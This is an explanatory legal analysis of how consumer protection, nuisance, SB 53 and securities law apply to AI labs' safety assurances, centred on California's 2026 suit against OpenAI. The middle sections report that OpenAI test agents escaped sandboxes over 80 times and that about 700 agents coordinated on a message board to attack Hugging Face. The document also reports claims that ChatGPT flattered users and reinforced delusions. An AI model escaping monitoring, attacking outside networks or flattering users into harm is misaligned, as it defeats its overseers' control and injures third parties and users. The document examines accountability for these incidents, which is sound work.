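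The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It ordinarily treats claims about health and safety as material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from accessing its customers' meetings, while holding keys that could give it access. The FTC only had to compare the advertising with the software. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme.

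A practice can also be unfair without any false statement if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks that order.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each adjective is a separate ground for a claim.

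- A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The UCL can therefore add remedies to a statute that has weak ones of its own.
- Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the practice, and others ask whether it offends a policy that lawmakers have already adopted.
- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to show that the company knew its statement was false or that anyone believed it.

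Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, but the attorney general can sue without showing any loss.

Neither law covers puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to take as fact. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a false-advertising case about grass seed, an appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but let the dispute over "50% Less Mowing" continue, because tests could disprove that claim. AI labs' statements about safety also range from vague praise to testable claims.

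| Statement by a lab | How a court would probably treat it | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Its AI will benefit all of humanity | A hope, or puffery | Nothing available today |
| Safety is "core" to its mission | Puffery on its own, though it can add to the effect of more specific claims | Perhaps internal messages |
| It tests dangerous models in isolation and under constant monitoring | A statement of fact | Logs, alerts and incident reports |
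| It will publish a risk assessment with each release | A promise | A missing assessment, with evidence that the lab never meant to publish one |

Many real statements fall between these. "Robust monitoring" has no agreed meaning, so a lab that caught nine incidents out of ten could defend the phrase. It would have much more trouble defending it if an experiment had run unmonitored for days.

### California's suit against OpenAI

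On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He alleges they violated California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and created a public nuisance.

California Attorney General Bonta's deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about its testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated environments) secure enough to contain them. Bonta says this was misleading because OpenAI removed the protections it builds into released models when experimenting with new ones, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and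 attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, though the state's press release gives the number as "at least 80". According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta also alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days.

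The 80 incidents do not by themselves prove deception. If OpenAI's staff caught most of them within minutes, that would be some evidence that the monitoring worked. If OpenAI learned of many of them from the victims, as it did with Hugging Face, its assurances would be hard to defend. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

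OpenAI could also argue that the assurances were not material, since most people who pay for ChatGPT do not choose it because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models. That argument is weaker for businesses that let OpenAI's agents into their networks, because they need to know whether the company can control those agents. The complaint acknowledges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but a general warning that AI is dangerous would not correct a specific claim that the company had contained its own models.

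The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said. In California, a public nuisance is a harm or serious interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and public officials can ask a court to end it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors despite knowing it was dangerous, and required them to help pay for removing the hazard. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI could answer that the known attacks affected a limited number of organisations and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

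Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from those practices.

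The penalties would depend on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant. If each misleading message to a customer counted, a million messages would allow up to $2.5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications as violations. Judges set the amount within the maximum, considering how serious the conduct was and how much the defendant can pay.

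OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other labs' behaviour may help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unfair by industry standards, but it does not affect whether OpenAI's own statements were true. Reports published after July cannot make earlier assurances accurate, though they may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary.

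Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December.

### Why California used consumer law

Bonta also supervises the Foundation's charitable assets and has a signed memorandum with it, yet he chose laws he could use against any business. He is not known to have explained that choice publicly, so any account of his reasons is inferred from the documents.

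One reason may be that deception is easier to prove. Showing a breach of the memorandum's mission-only rule would probably require OpenAI's board papers. To prove deception, Bonta needs OpenAI's public statements, which he already has, and evidence of how it ran its tests. The admission about 80 incidents provides some of that evidence.

The UCL also lets Bonta seek penalties, which the memorandum does not, and he can seek them from both organisations. He can name the Foundation because the UCL, unlike the FTC Act, covers corporations that do not operate for profit.

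A charity case might also have been awkward because he had accepted OpenAI's new structure a year earlier. In May the Economic Security Project published a statement in which Teri Olle, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urged him to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". Suing over OpenAI's testing lets him act against the company without conceding that the agreement was inadequate.

Bringing a consumer case limits what Bonta can win. A judge might order OpenAI to monitor its tests and prove that its sandboxes are secure, but would be unlikely to replace the Foundation's directors. Still, the Foundation is a defendant, so Bonta can ask what its Safety and Security Committee knew, and he could use the answers in a later charity case.

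### Other state, federal and private actions

California's case is one of several against AI labs under consumer protection law. Most of the others are about harm to ChatGPT's users rather than attacks on outside networks.

| Action | Legal basis | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 attorneys general investigate OpenAI (June) | State consumer protection powers | Investigation; New York has served a subpoena |
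| Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman (1 June) | Florida's deceptive practices act and public nuisance | Complaint filed |
| Eight other states sue OpenAI (14 October) | State consumer protection laws | Complaints filed in eight state courts |
| FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (14 October) | The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Gathering evidence |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sue five AI companies (12 November) | California's UCL | Complaint filed |

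Florida's case relies most on OpenAI's public-interest form. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's founding promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and contrasts it with the capped-profit company and the later removal of the caps. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". These passages help portray OpenAI as dishonest, but a judge may regard them as puffery or history. Florida has a stronger argument about assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, because parents could have relied on them and evidence of harm could disprove them.

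The state justifies suing the Foundation by describing it as the body that governs OpenAI and sets its safety mission. If the Foundation argues that it has little to do with ChatGPT, it will undermine OpenAI's assurance to California and Delaware that the nonprofit is in control.

New York's subpoena in the 42-state investigation of OpenAI covers advertising, health data, children, older users and internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young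 people that many other AI products lack.

Some states have also asked for limits on testing. Arkansas is suing OpenAI for $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing (Stan 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). After the Hugging Face attack, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve its records and stop the tests responsible for the attack until it could show they were safe. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

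Anthropic is among the companies facing the FTC's demands. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to make senior executives testify. With both the marketing and the incident records, the FTC could compare what each company advertised with what it knew.

The private suit seeks a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs believe these warnings, so they mainly argue that the companies are endangering the public despite knowing the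 risk.

The nonprofits' first obstacle will be standing, because a private UCL plaintiff must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because it had diverted staff time to dealing with the insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to make the same argument if they spent resources responding to AI incidents, not just preparing a lawsuit.

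### How SB 53 makes a safety framework enforceable

Before 2026, a lab that ignored its own published safety policy broke no law unless the policy had misled someone or was part of a contract. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. If a lab writes that it will not release a model with certain hacking skills until a particular safeguard is ready, releasing the model early can break the law even if nobody has read the framework.

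The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

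Under California's SB 53, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million. One million dollars is about 0.0001% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation.

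The UCL might strengthen SB 53, because a breach of SB 53 is also an unlawful practice under the UCL. The attorney general could seek a UCL order requiring a lab to follow its framework, and private plaintiffs who had lost money might try to do the same. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had removed customers' right to sue under that law. No court is known to have decided whether the UCL can be used to enforce SB 53.

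### Disputes over OpenAI's compliance

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not.

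In that dispute, OpenAI could be wrong about what its framework required and still have claimed in good faith to have complied. Good faith would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, but vague wording makes such a failure hard to prove.

In its second complaint, in September, the group said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This complaint is easier to check than the first because it depends on whether OpenAI published the assessments, though OpenAI might argue about when they were due. California is not publicly known to have sought SB 53 penalties over either complaint.

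*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Lawmakers had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. They had also exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public disclosure, according to a California Legislature analysis. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so the public had no assessment to compare with what happened.

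SB 53's duty to follow a published framework is separate from its duty to report incidents, so Bonta's allegation that OpenAI neglected the monitoring in its Preparedness Framework might support an SB 53 claim if that monitoring was part of the framework OpenAI published under the law. The title of his complaint cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, possibly because an SB 53 claim would have required arguing about the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, though this is only an inference.

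In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What securities law adds

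A lab that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks in a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in the offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in that document without proving that the company intended to mislead them. A buyer who paid Anthropic's offering price of $83 and sold at $60 after such an error came to light could claim $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause.

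For later statements, investors usually rely on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss. The rule also covers private companies, so OpenAI's current shareholders could already use it. Stock-market investors can sue as a group more easily because courts usually presume that they relied on the market price.

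A company that warns investors about a risk can still be sued if it leaves out that the harm has already happened. In *In re Facebook* (2023), an appeals court let shareholders sue over Facebook's warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data, because the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint notes. That warning is frank, but a lab that described an escape from testing as only a possibility when its agents had already escaped could face the same claim as Facebook.

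General promises about values are weak evidence in these cases too. Shareholders sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business". In 2023 an appeals court stopped them from suing as a group because they couldn't use later bad news to show that such general statements had affected the share price. A lab's claim that "Safety is core to our mission" would probably have the same problem.

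Securities law also compensates only investors who lose money, so it offers no damages if a lab hides a dangerous incident and its share price keeps rising. The company would pay most damages, so its current shareholders would in effect bear them. The strongest effect on safety may come earlier, when lawyers and underwriters make executives support each claim with evidence before the share sale.

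### The incentive to promise less

All these laws give labs a reason to say less. Suppose one lab promises to keep every test agent off the internet and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If an agent at each lab gets onto the internet, the first lab has broken a specific promise, but the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. The lab with the stricter promise may therefore face the greater risk of a deception claim.

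SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot stay silent. But each lab chooses most of its own commitments, and can weaken them if it publishes the change and a short reason within 30 days. A lab that did this before releasing a model would avoid breaking its earlier promise, although customers, journalists and regulators could question the published change.

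Competition gives labs a reason to say more, because businesses and governments that buy AI may want specific assurances in their contracts. A lab can also lower the legal risk of a specific promise without withdrawing it, by stating the limits of its monitoring and correcting a claim as soon as it stops being true. The incentive to say less is weakest where the law concerns conduct. California, for example, could bring its nuisance claim against a lab that had never said anything about safety.
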